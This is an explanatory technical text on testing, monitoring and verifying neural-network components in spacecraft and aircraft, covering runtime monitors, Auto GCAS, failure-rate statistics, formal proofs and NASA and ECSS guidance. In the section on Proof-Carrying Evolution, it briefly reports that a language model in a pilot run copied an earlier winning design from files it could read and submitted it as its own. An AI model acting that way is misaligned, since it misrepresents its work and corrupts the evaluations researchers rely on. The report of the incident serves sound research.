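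*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller then steers. Engineers could easily check the steering rule, but both the controller and the monitor need the aircraft's position, which the network supplies.

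Suppose the network mistakes a long crack in the runway for the centre line and estimates that the aircraft is centred. The controller then does not correct the steering. A monitor that relied on the same estimate would not detect the error, even as the aircraft rolled onto the grass.

He and Schumann note that their monitor's signals come from the system itself and cannot include the true position. The monitor therefore also uses signals from the navigation system and the aircraft. If one network performs badly, the monitor can switch to a second network or to a trusted fallback. One network was slightly biased on one side of the line, and the other was less accurate far out on the opposite side. Switching between them helps with those errors, but a dirty camera lens could cause errors in both.

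The docking craft from the previous section could hit the port if its position estimate were wrong. At 50 metres from the port, its speed limit is 1.0 metre per second. If a vision network measured 50 metres when the true distance was 40, the monitor would allow the craft to move at 0.95 metres per second. But the craft needs 45 metres to stop from that speed, so even if it braked fully from that moment, it would hit the port at about 0.32 metres per second.

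### Allowing for error

If engineers know the largest possible error, the monitor can assume the worst. Let *d* and *v* be the measured distance and speed, and let *e*<sub>d</sub> and *e*<sub>v</sub> be their largest errors. With a greatest deceleration of *a*, the craft can certainly stop in time if

*v* + *e*<sub>v</sub> ≤ √(2*a*(*d* − *e*<sub>d</sub>)).

| Largest distance error | Speed limit at a measured 50 m, if the speed is exact |
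|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.98 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.89 m/s |
| 30 m | 0.63 m/s |

A 10-metre error slows the craft only slightly at this distance, but if the error stayed the same throughout the approach, the monitor would stop the craft at a measured distance of 10 metres and it could never dock. The sensor therefore has to become more accurate as the craft gets closer.

For a radar, engineers can often derive an error bound from the physics of the device and then test it. For a vision network, they usually have only a record of how often it was wrong on test pictures. A network that processes ten pictures a second and is off by more than 2 metres on one in 1,000 will break a 2-metre bound once every 100 seconds on average. Software can reject a sudden jump in distance, so one bad picture does little harm. But consecutive pictures look alike, so glare that spoils one may spoil the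 next fifty.

A second sensor of a different kind can catch such a run of errors. If a camera measures 50 metres and a laser measures 40, and each should be accurate to within 2, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor can use the shorter distance until they agree. This protects the craft if one sensor overestimates the distance, but not if both do. It also lets a faulty laser halt a good approach by reading too short.

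Software can sometimes identify a faulty component. Engineers at JPL have proposed a test environment for a program called MONSID, which compares a spacecraft's behaviour with models of its hardware and motion. When the behaviour doesn't match the models, the program sets aside the model of one component at a time. If the remaining models and measurements are then consistent, that component is probably faulty. The method needs enough overlapping measurements to tell one fault from another.

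Simpler checks, such as looking for a missing "heartbeat" signal, matter because a safety system with bad data can itself be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 whose failed navigation unit could cause an automatic recovery to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16's system must therefore not act when something it depends on has failed, which is sensible when a pilot is flying. If a network were flying alone, switching off the monitor would leave the network unsupervised, so the backup would have to take over and manage without the failed sensor.

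### Watchdogs for unfamiliar conditions

A *watchdog* is a monitor that estimates whether a learned component is performing well or is outside the conditions it was tested in. In their 2026 framework for spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues describe one that monitors a neural network's hidden units. Engineers run the network through many simulations and record the hidden units' outputs and the network's performance. They then fit a statistical model that predicts performance from those outputs. In flight, the model predicts how well the network will perform, and a separate score measures how far the situation is from the simulated ones.

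Such a warning can come early enough to be useful, and in a satellite test it came several minutes early. But unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult. A network might land a spacecraft well beside a crater unlike any in its training pictures, and a watchdog that stopped it because the crater was unfamiliar would interrupt a good landing.

Missing a real error is worse than raising a false alarm. If a network has never learned to recognise boulders in deep shadow, its hidden units may respond to a shadowed boulder just as they do to clear ground, so the watchdog has nothing unusual to detect. The watchdog may also miss the same hazards as the network if engineers fitted it with data from the same simulator. An alarm is therefore a good reason to switch to the backup sooner, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the network is right.

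### Safe mode

When something goes wrong on a robotic spacecraft, the usual backup is *safe mode*. The spacecraft stops its normal work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts controllers on Earth. It can wait because a stable orbit needs no engine and sunlight keeps the batteries charged, so engineers may have days to find the fault.

Safe mode puts protecting the vehicle ahead of completing the mission. In 2026 the commercial spacecraft Link was on its way to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope when it lost two of its three reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it. *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* (Foust, 2026) reports that engineers stabilised Link with its thrusters, but it could no longer attach to the telescope. NASA and the company behind Link gave up on the rescue.

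Safe mode also depends on someone responding to the spacecraft's call for help. For the Lunar Gateway, a station meant to orbit the Moon, engineers prepared an automatic response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes how the onboard planner builds this response from simpler actions. Engineers defined the response in data rather than code because the schedule limited their ability to update the flight software. The data need as much checking as the code would have.

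"Stop and wait" is more complicated for a group of spacecraft. NASA's HelioSwarm mission, which aims to launch in 2029, will use eight small satellites and a larger hub that relays all their messages to Earth. A small satellite that shuts down may be in no danger itself but could drift towards another spacecraft. If the hub stops relaying messages, all eight small satellites lose contact with the ground, even if they are working normally.

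HelioSwarm's engineers therefore need to know how a fault in one place affects the rest. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) reports that a team generated two kinds of analysis directly from a computer model of the early design. A *failure modes and effects analysis* starts with a broken part and works out the consequences. A *fault tree* starts with a bad outcome, such as losing contact with a satellite, and works back to possible causes, such as a dead radio on the satellite or a power failure on the hub.

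Generating these analyses from the model makes them easier to update as the design changes, but they include only the faults and connections that someone put in the model. They show what the onboard software must handle but not whether it will handle it.

Engineers can make waiting safer through their choice of orbits. Paletta and Arunkumar propose a fault management design for small satellites flying close together. It uses *passively safe* relative orbits, on which a satellite that loses control should drift clear of the others. The satellites can also swap leader and follower roles, so the formation does not depend on any single satellite.

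### When stopping is impossible

A lander descending to the Moon on its engine has no safe mode. If the engine stops when the lander is 100 metres up and descending at 5 metres per second, it will hit the ground in about 8 seconds, at nearly 19 metres per second. One of Orion's computers can take 22 seconds to reset. A lander with a single computer that took that long would crash before the computer recovered.

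Hovering gives the crew time but uses propellant. With an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second, a hovering lander burns about 3% of its mass every minute. Once fuel is included in the state, hovering cannot be the final safe state because the lander cannot hover indefinitely.

Stopping would be dangerous, and the lander must therefore be *fail-operational*, meaning that it can keep performing a function after a failure. During the 1969 landing, Apollo 11's guidance computer ran short of capacity and restarted several times, but each restart dropped less important jobs and resumed the essential ones quickly enough for the descent to continue.

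A lander's backup can either finish the landing or abort to orbit. Both need a working engine, steering and some knowledge of the vehicle's motion. An abort needs no safe landing site, but the lander must first stop falling. If it is descending at 30 metres per second and its engine can give it a net upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 225 metres to stop. If the switch to the backup leaves the engine off for 4 seconds, it needs about 466 metres.

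In their 2026 framework, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a *recovery* guardrail, which only prevents a particular harm, from a *reversionary* one, which can take over and complete the mission. A lander needs a reversionary guardrail close to the ground, where an abort may no longer be possible. This weakens the main attraction of the simplex architecture, its simple backup. If a neural network is on board because conventional software cannot find boulders reliably, a simple backup will not find them reliably either. It could steer for a site that engineers chose in advance from maps, but with a greater risk of landing on a rock.

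### Why pilots leave Auto GCAS on

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses navigation data, a stored terrain map and the aircraft's known performance to predict a crash. If one is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, fighter pilots were among the system's early opponents. Its designers had to persuade them that it would not take control when they didn't need help.

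They ranked the requirements in an order that may seem backward for a safety system. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

| Priority | Examples |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is too slow; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
| Do not interfere | No recovery during landings; the pilot can turn the system off |
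| Prevent collisions | Pull up if the predicted path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer |

A sudden pull-up beside a tanker aircraft could cause a collision, so it makes sense to forbid one there, but each such exception leaves a gap in the system's protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system. One had become disoriented on a landing approach. The system might not have saved him even if his aircraft had carried it, because it must not interfere with landings.

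To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated its timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. The designers measured timing by *time available*, which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available.

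This leaves very little room for error. In the May 2016 rescue described earlier, the F-16 fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, a rate at which it would lose at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. The cockpit had already played two spoken warnings, "altitude" and then "pull up", but the student pilot was unconscious and could not respond. The student came round during the automatic recovery and pulled harder.

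In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative, the failure rate was below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. This figure covers only recoveries that the system made, so it doesn't measure how often the system would fail to start one.

Auto GCAS also has a good record in service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and that Israel's F-16s would get it too. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same totals but still lists plans for 2020 as upcoming, so the count may be out of date.

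Fabara (2012) cites 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, before the automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths, so its developers expect it to miss some. Lockheed Martin counts saves but not the equipped aircraft that still hit the ground, and a success rate requires both numbers.

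### False alarms and missed detections

A *false alarm* is an intervention when no harm was coming, and a *missed detection* is a failure to intervene when harm was coming. Moving the trigger usually reduces one and increases the other. If Auto GCAS acted 5 seconds before the last possible moment, it could tolerate larger errors in its terrain map, but it would often take control from pilots who were about to pull up anyway.

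False alarms can outnumber saves because real emergencies are rare. Suppose F-16s make 100,000 low dives and 10 of them would end in a crash. A system that wrongly intervened in 1% of the harmless dives would cause about 1,000 unnecessary recoveries for at most 10 saves. To keep false alarms below saves, it would have to wrongly intervene in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 harmless dives.

Pilots respond to false alarms. One told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If *β* is the share of imminent crashes that the system misses and *q* is the share that occur while it is switched on, it prevents

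(1 − *β*) × *q*

of the crashes, provided that its recoveries work. A sensitive system that misses 0.1% but is on for only 80% of dangerous dives prevents about 80% of crashes. One that misses 2% but is on for 99% prevents about 97%. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, which gives them less protection but a reason not to switch it off altogether.

The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm causes only a short delay. On a lunar descent, both mistakes are serious. An unnecessary abort loses the landing and exposes the crew to the risks of flying back to orbit and docking. As with manual control, a monitor makes the flight safer only if it prevents more losses than it causes.

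### Obeying every limit and still failing

Auto GCAS protects against flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), so even a perfect version would leave about three-quarters of the aircraft losses. For example, its pull-up cannot replace lost thrust. On 3 December 2025, an F-16 from the US Air Force's Thunderbirds display team crashed into a lakebed in California after the pilot ejected. Turned vanes in the compressor had started a chain of damage that left the aircraft with too little thrust to stay airborne, according to *Turned Compressor Vanes Led to Loss of Thrust in Thunderbird F-16 Crash* (Satam, 2026).

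Adding limits can create conflicts between them. One safety system might command an aircraft to climb away from a hill while another commands it to descend to avoid a second aircraft, even if each is provably safe by itself. Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined their ground and mid-air collision avoidance systems into one that handles both dangers. Engineers must decide beforehand which limit takes priority when no command satisfies them all. For example, a satellite may have to stop pointing at its target to keep the Sun out of its sensor.

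The backup can also cause harm that the limits don't cover. A docking craft slows down by firing its thrusters towards the station. A backup that waits until the last moment and then brakes at full strength could prevent the collision but blast the station's solar panels with exhaust. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *innocuity* for the requirement that a safety response have no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system.

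A controller can endanger the crew by being too cautious. Suppose a docking craft carries astronauts with 10 hours of air left, and its network learned in training to put avoiding collisions above almost everything else. The craft approaches the port at 1 millimetre per second. At 50 metres from the port it is far below the speed limit, so the monitor never intervenes, but docking will take nearly 14 hours.

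Engineers can add the remaining air to the state. From rest at a distance *d*, the quickest possible docking takes 2√(*d*/*a*), or about 141 seconds from 50 metres. The craft must always have enough air for that time, plus a margin. Braking to a halt no longer keeps the crew safe indefinitely, because they use up air while they wait, so the backup must be able to finish the docking.

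## Testing and proving the learned component itself

Runtime assurance can keep a spacecraft within its limits whatever its network does, but it cannot make the network perform well. Close to the ground, a lander may have no simple backup. Engineers therefore also need direct evidence about the network. They can run it many times and count the failures, or prove that it behaves correctly for every input in some range.

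### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose a network fails on a fraction *p* of missions, and that the missions are independent. The chance that it completes *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. If engineers see no failures, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance:

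*e*<sup>−*np*</sup> < 0.05, so *p* > ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A clean record of *n* tests therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/*n*.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 per mission | About 1,500 missions |
| 1 in 10,000 per approach | About 30,000 approaches |
| 1 in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The last row is civil aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure. Greater confidence takes more tests. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) sets a target failure rate of 1 in 500 for a network that recognises stop signs, but at 99.99% confidence. Meeting that target would take about 4,600 tests without a failure.

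A network has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 500 missions would complete 1,500 missions without a failure only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would do so about 74% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so engineers could still meet the 1-in-500 target by completing about 2,400 missions in all. But if they retrain the network after the failure, they must start counting again because it is a new network.

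A finished network always gives the same answer to the same input, so its failures are not random, and repeating the same 1,500 simulated missions would add no evidence. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. The failure rate can rise without any change to the weights if difficult inputs become more common. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that a measured rate only approximates the rate in operation, because nobody knows the true mix of critical and ordinary events. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also considers the possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass the test.

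Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is approaching a no-entry sign. Pai works down from the aircraft's safety target to a failure probability of 1 in 5,000 for the learned component. The network examines 12 images in the time available, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

Suppose that six detections in 12 images are enough and the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the component overlooks about 1 sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows. If fog makes the network either detect the sign in all 12 images or miss it in all 12, the component overlooks 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the allowed rate. Engineers therefore need to test whole sequences of images as well as single ones.

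### What simulation and earlier flights add

A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours in 125 days, but the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator left out a cause of failure that occurs once in a million real hours, the test could finish without a failure even though the real failure rate was a thousand times the target.

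Engineers can also test rare conditions more often than they occur and then weight the results by their real frequency, a method called *importance sampling*. In a simple case, suppose a thruster sticks on 1 docking in 1,000. If engineers simulate 3,000 dockings with a stuck thruster and see no failures, the failure rate in that condition is at most about 1 in 1,000, so stuck thrusters cause at most about 1 failure per million dockings overall. Waiting for thrusters to stick by chance would have taken about 3 million dockings. The result depends on estimating the frequency of stuck thrusters correctly. If they actually stick on 1 docking in 100, the bound is ten times too low.

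Earlier flights can also shorten a test. If a previous version of a controller completed 1,000 missions without a failure, and engineers have good reason to think the new one is at least as reliable, 500 more would complete the 1,500. If they count each old mission as half a new one, they need 1,000 more. The cargo flights that preceded Crew Dragon provided this kind of evidence. Retraining a network weakens the case for counting old missions.

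### The operating domain

A failure rate means little unless engineers state the conditions it applies to. The conditions in which a component must work are called its *operational design domain*, or operating domain. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The paper's simplified domain has two parameters: the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles, and the approach angle, from 1 to 7 degrees and usually near 3. A fuller description adds others, such as location and time of day. It also needs the expected frequency of each condition, because the failure rate depends on how often each one occurs.

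*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a component and what it meets in use. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, give changes in weather and time of day as examples. If a shift takes the component outside its operating domain, the total failure probability has two parts:

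P(failure) = P(failure | inside) × P(inside) + P(failure | outside) × P(outside).

A network that fails on 1 mission in 10,000 inside its domain might fail on half of those outside it. If 1% of missions leave the domain, it fails on about 1 mission in 200 overall, even though the tests correctly measured its failure rate inside the domain.

A shift in conditions can also raise the failure rate when the conditions stay within the domain. Suppose a landing network fails on 1 landing in 100 when the Sun is low and never when it is high. If 5% of the test landings have a low Sun, the measured rate is 1 in 2,000. At the lunar South Pole, where the Sun is always low, the same network would fail on 1 landing in 100.

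Agogino and colleagues want the data to be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Engineers can look for gaps by dividing each parameter into bands and counting the examples in every combination. Three parameters with ten bands each have 1,000 combinations, which a large data set can fill, but ten parameters have 10 billion. Engineers can instead check that every pair of bands from two different parameters appears somewhere, which for ten parameters means 4,500 pairs. This check would reveal if no picture combined a low Sun with a steep slope, but it could miss a problem that arises only when a third condition is also present. Neither method can reveal a parameter that nobody listed, such as the dust that a lander's engine raises.

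The test data must also be independent of the training data. Durand and colleagues keep all images from one landing in the same set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. They propose that a separate team hold the final test set.

Their final test set contained 3,488 real images from only nine flights. Success on all nine would have ruled out only failure rates above about 28% per flight, and the target was 1 in 10,000 per approach. They therefore tested the network in a simulator, using an algorithm to choose the most informative conditions to try next. To illustrate what to do about a bad result, they stopped the algorithm early, when its estimated failure rate was 58 times the target.

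One remedy was to switch the network on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it met the target. Narrowing the domain removes failures without changing the network's weights, but something else has to guide the aircraft farther out, and the system must reliably detect when the aircraft has entered the domain.

### Proving a property of a network

*Formal verification* covers every input in a range at once. The engineer states a property, such as "for every closing speed in this range, the braking command is never negative", and a program called a verifier tries to prove it. The basic method passes the whole range through the network one layer at a time and tracks the smallest and largest value each unit could produce.

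Consider a braking network with two hidden units. Its input, *x*, is again how much too fast the ship is closing, in tenths of a metre per second, and [*z*] again means *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

braking = [*x*] − [*x* − 1],

where 1 is full braking. A negative value would push the ship towards the port. The engineer wants to prove that this never happens when *x* is between 0 and 2.

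| Range of *x* | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on the braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |

The network is fine, but the first attempt fails because its lower bound of −1 is too loose. The bound combines the first unit's smallest value, at *x* = 0, with the second unit's largest, at *x* = 2, but these never occur together. Splitting the range at *x* = 1 gives the second and third rows, where the braking is never below zero, which completes the proof.

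The upper bound on braking in the third row is still 2, twice the possible maximum. Splitting the range further would tighten it, but keeping the formula is better because it gives the exact value. When *x* is between 1 and 2, both units are on, so the braking is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Practical verifiers mix these techniques and also produce counterexamples. If one had checked whether the faulty network in the coverage example always brakes when the ship is too fast, it would have returned an input such as *x* = 5.

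The computation needed to verify a network grows quickly, because every unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases to check. Verifiers have succeeded on the small networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. But Durand and colleagues found verifiers too slow and too restricted for real aerospace vision networks, so they chose statistical testing instead.

Vision also lacks good properties to prove, because engineers cannot define a boulder in terms of pixels. They usually prove the narrower property that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture would not alter the network's answer. This covers sensor noise reasonably well, but a change in the angle of the Sun alters thousands of pixels at once and falls outside the proof.

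A partial proof can still reduce the number of tests needed. If engineers prove a program correct on all but a fraction *w* of the inputs it will receive, they need to test only that fraction, and the number of tests falls to 3*w* divided by the target rate. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that with *w* at 1 in 1,000, the 3 billion runs become 3 million. This reduction assumes that engineers know exactly how often each input occurs. Their tool handles only programs that use simple integer arithmetic, so it could not yet do this for a neural network.

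### From one command to a whole flight

A *closed-loop* proof covers the vehicle's motion as well as the controller's commands, because even if every command is reasonable, a vehicle still within its limits may already be unable to avoid an accident. The verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state, works out which commands the controller could give in that box, and uses the physics to find a new box containing every state the vehicle could reach next. It repeats this for each step. If no box touches an unsafe state, every flight from the starting box is safe for the period the calculation covers. If a later set of boxes also fits entirely inside an earlier one, the vehicle will stay safe indefinitely.

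Long flights are difficult to verify because each box must contain all the reachable states and usually contains others too. For example, if a square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around it after the first step is about 1.4 times as wide. The verifier then turns that whole box, including its empty corners, and puts a wider box around it. After 20 steps, the box is about 1,000 times as wide as the square, which has not grown. A box that large will probably overlap unsafe states, and the proof will fail even if the controller is perfect.

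Engineers can use many small boxes or more flexible shapes, but the number of boxes rises steeply with the number of state variables. Also, for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switching, no algorithm can always decide whether the system will reach an unsafe state.

### Docking in 13 dimensions

In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) studied docking with a full description of the craft's motion, which takes 13 numbers: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation. They wanted to find the *reach-avoid tube*, the set of states from which the craft can reach the port within a given time without hitting the target. A computer can calculate the tube on a grid for simple problems, but a grid with 51 points along each of 13 dimensions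 would have about 10<sup>22</sup> points.

They trained a network to approximate the tube instead. Its output is meant to be zero or negative inside the tube and positive outside. The controller fires the thrusters in whichever direction lowers the output fastest. A second network estimates the danger of a collision and overrides the first when its estimate is too high.

In 10,000 simulated attempts from random starting states, the craft docked 98.88% of the time, collided 0.58% of the time and ran out of time in the rest. The network far outperformed the alternatives tested, including a conventional planner that never docked in 500 attempts and needed almost 20 seconds for each decision, compared with 16 milliseconds for the network.

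These measured rates carry statistical uncertainty, and the true collision rate in the simulator is probably between 0.45% and 0.75%. That range is not an estimate for a real mission. It may be too high because some of the random starts may have made a collision unavoidable, or too low because the simulation had no disturbances and the target did not tumble.

The network's tube is not guaranteed to be correct either. Thorup and colleagues could compare it with a grid calculation only in a simpler, six-dimensional version. The network recognised 81% of the states inside the grid's tube and accepted 0.15% of those outside it, though some of these disagreements may be errors in the grid. They had no grid calculation to compare with in 13 dimensions, and they leave verifying the network for future work. The override is itself a trained network, so it does not provide the proof that a simplex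 architecture would.

### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

By contrast, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, chose a simpler docking problem in two spatial dimensions and a kind of learned controller that is easier to verify. The controller divides the possible states into a very large number of cells and gives one fixed command in each, so the verifier does not have to estimate what the controller might do.

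When a proof fails, the method searches backward from the unsafe state for the latest moment when a different command would have avoided it. It then changes the command in the corresponding cell and checks again. All other cells stay unchanged, whereas retraining could alter the behaviour everywhere.

| Controller | Safe runs in simulation before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
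|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

All three controllers ended with a proof that covered every starting state in the region and more than 850 steps, until the craft had docked. In a 2025 verification competition, no entry had proved even a 40-step version for the whole of a smaller starting region. In the worst controller, 3,309 cells changed, less than 0.001% of its total.

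A second problem, steering a car around obstacles, shows how a clean test record differs from a proof. The original controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third step. The simulations may have missed a rare failure, since 1,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, or the boxes may have been too loose and the violation not real. Kresse and colleagues could not tell which, but changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, allowed the proof to succeed.

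The proof covers every state in the starting region, which no number of simulations could do. But like the simulations, it relies on a model of the vehicle's physics, so it may not hold if a real thruster is weaker than the modeled one. The method has also worked only on systems with few variables. One study measured a good success rate for a realistic craft and the other gave a proof for a simplified one, so neither provides a proof for a realistic craft.

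### Using AI to design a simpler controller

Engineers can avoid having to verify a neural network by using it only during design and flying a simpler controller. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used language models only on the ground, to suggest numbers for a simple control law. In their docking problem, the state *z* contains the craft's position and velocity in two directions. The thrust is *Kz*, where *K* is a table of eight numbers, so each thrust command is a weighted sum of the four values in *z*.

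Each suggestion comes with a *certificate*, here a Lyapunov function *V*(*z*) that measures how far the craft is from being safely docked. A checker uses exact fractions to confirm that *V* shrinks by at least a fixed factor *ρ* at every one-second step, and that *α*‖*z*‖² ≤ *V*(*z*) for some positive *α*. After *n* steps,

*α*‖*z*<sub>*n*</sub>‖² ≤ *V*(*z*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ *ρ*<sup>*n*</sup> *V*(*z*<sub>0</sub>).

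The right-hand side keeps falling, so there is a time by which the craft must be within 2 centimetres of the port and nearly at rest. In a typical result, *ρ* was 0.772, so after 38 seconds *V* had to be below 0.006% of its starting value, which was small enough to meet both conditions. The certificate also proves that the craft obeys a speed limit at every step. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, independently confirmed the best designs.

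| Method | Median proved docking time over 20 searches |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 seconds |
| Conventional optimiser that also adjusts the certificate | 40 seconds |
| Standard conventional design method | 52 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 seconds |

The best language models beat the standard method, but a conventional optimiser did about as well once it could adjust the certificate too. The stronger result is that checking designs during the search worked better than looking for proofs afterwards. When a conventional search kept some proved designs at each stage, 515 of 10,120 new designs had valid certificates. Without that rule, none did, and a later attempt to find certificates succeeded for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. A team that trains for performance first and looks for a proof later may find that no proof is available.

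The checker decides which designs to accept, so nobody has to trust the language model. In one pilot run, a model found an earlier winning design in files it could read and submitted it as its own. That spoiled the comparison between search methods, but a copied design with a valid proof is still safe. The checking tools do need scrutiny. Reviewers discovered that an early version of the audit would accept a forged proof of a false statement, and Jain and colleagues replaced that version.

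Insisting on a strong guarantee reduces performance. Jain and colleagues ran some searches for the lowest simulated mission cost and others for a short proved docking time, accepting only proved designs in both. The designs from the second group had simulated costs of 1.99 to 3.57, while the three newest models reached 0.73 to 0.76 when they searched for low cost. The low-cost designs were proved to dock only within 205 to 7,224 seconds, though they may dock much sooner.

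The guarantees also weaken as the model becomes more realistic. The main comparison assumed unlimited thrust. With a thrust limit, 11 of the 12 docking designs that Jain and colleagues checked still had proofs, but the proved times were up to 2.2 times as long. Even with perfect velocity measurements, the proofs hold only if the position error is no more than about a millimetre, which requires a very accurate sensor.

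The largest drawback of such a controller is its limited capability. A controller made of eight numbers can steer a craft through the last metre of a docking, but it cannot find a boulder in a picture. A lander that needs to detect boulders will still carry a learned component that engineers can test but not fully prove.

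## Whether to admit learned components: the rules and the arguments

Engineers may be unable to prove that a neural network for landing works even after testing it thoroughly, so someone has to decide whether it may fly. NASA, the European space industry and Europe's aviation regulator have published documents on this decision, but most are guidance or still in draft. Engineers disagree about how much evidence is enough.

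### NASA's advice and NASA's rules

NASA's software engineering handbook is a website that explains how to meet the agency's software rules. NASA (2026) describes it as bringing together directive NPR 7150.2 and standard NASA-STD-8739.8, with the reasons behind them and guidance on following them. NASA devotes two of its topics to AI: 7.25 covers software engineering and 8.25 covers assurance. Topic 8.25, NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, makes three points about safety-critical software that seem to conflict:

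- Until agency policy changes, projects should keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority approves a safety case and risk controls.
- "No provable means yet exists to certify AI/ML for safety-critical roles."
- A project can use AI as safety-critical code if it develops and vets a plan for development, training and testing.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. NASA wants it to describe the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk.

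One way to reconcile the three points is that NASA has no general method for proving that a network is safe, so a project cannot earn approval just by completing a checklist. As an exception, an authority can still judge one network in one role and accept the remaining risk. The project must explain why it needs AI in that role and whether the AI will act "with or without any other checks". A network whose commands pass through a trusted monitor should therefore be easier to justify than one connected directly to an engine.

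NASA also wants projects to maintain human oversight because no proof is available. Oversight is difficult when nobody has time to intervene. Elsewhere in the topic, NASA allows a project to keep people out of the control loop if it documents the limits of the AI's authority. For the last seconds of a landing, the only useful human oversight happens before the flight, when people decide what the network may do and what will check it.

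Topic 8.25 is guidance, and most of its recommendations use "should", while the directive is binding. A project that ignores the guidance does not automatically break a rule, but its network must still meet every applicable requirement in the directive.

NASA accepts that ordinary code coverage does not work for a network and asks engineers to show instead that each part of the network affects the output. The faulty braking network described earlier would pass this check too, because all four of its hidden units affect the braking.

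### The European handbook

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) is guidance for European space projects. Airbus led its working group, which also included ESA, the French and German space agencies and several companies, according to ESA's *Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*. The ECSS handbook concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and *unsupervised learning*, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. The guidance therefore suits a network that estimates position from labelled pictures better than a docking controller that learned by reinforcement learning.

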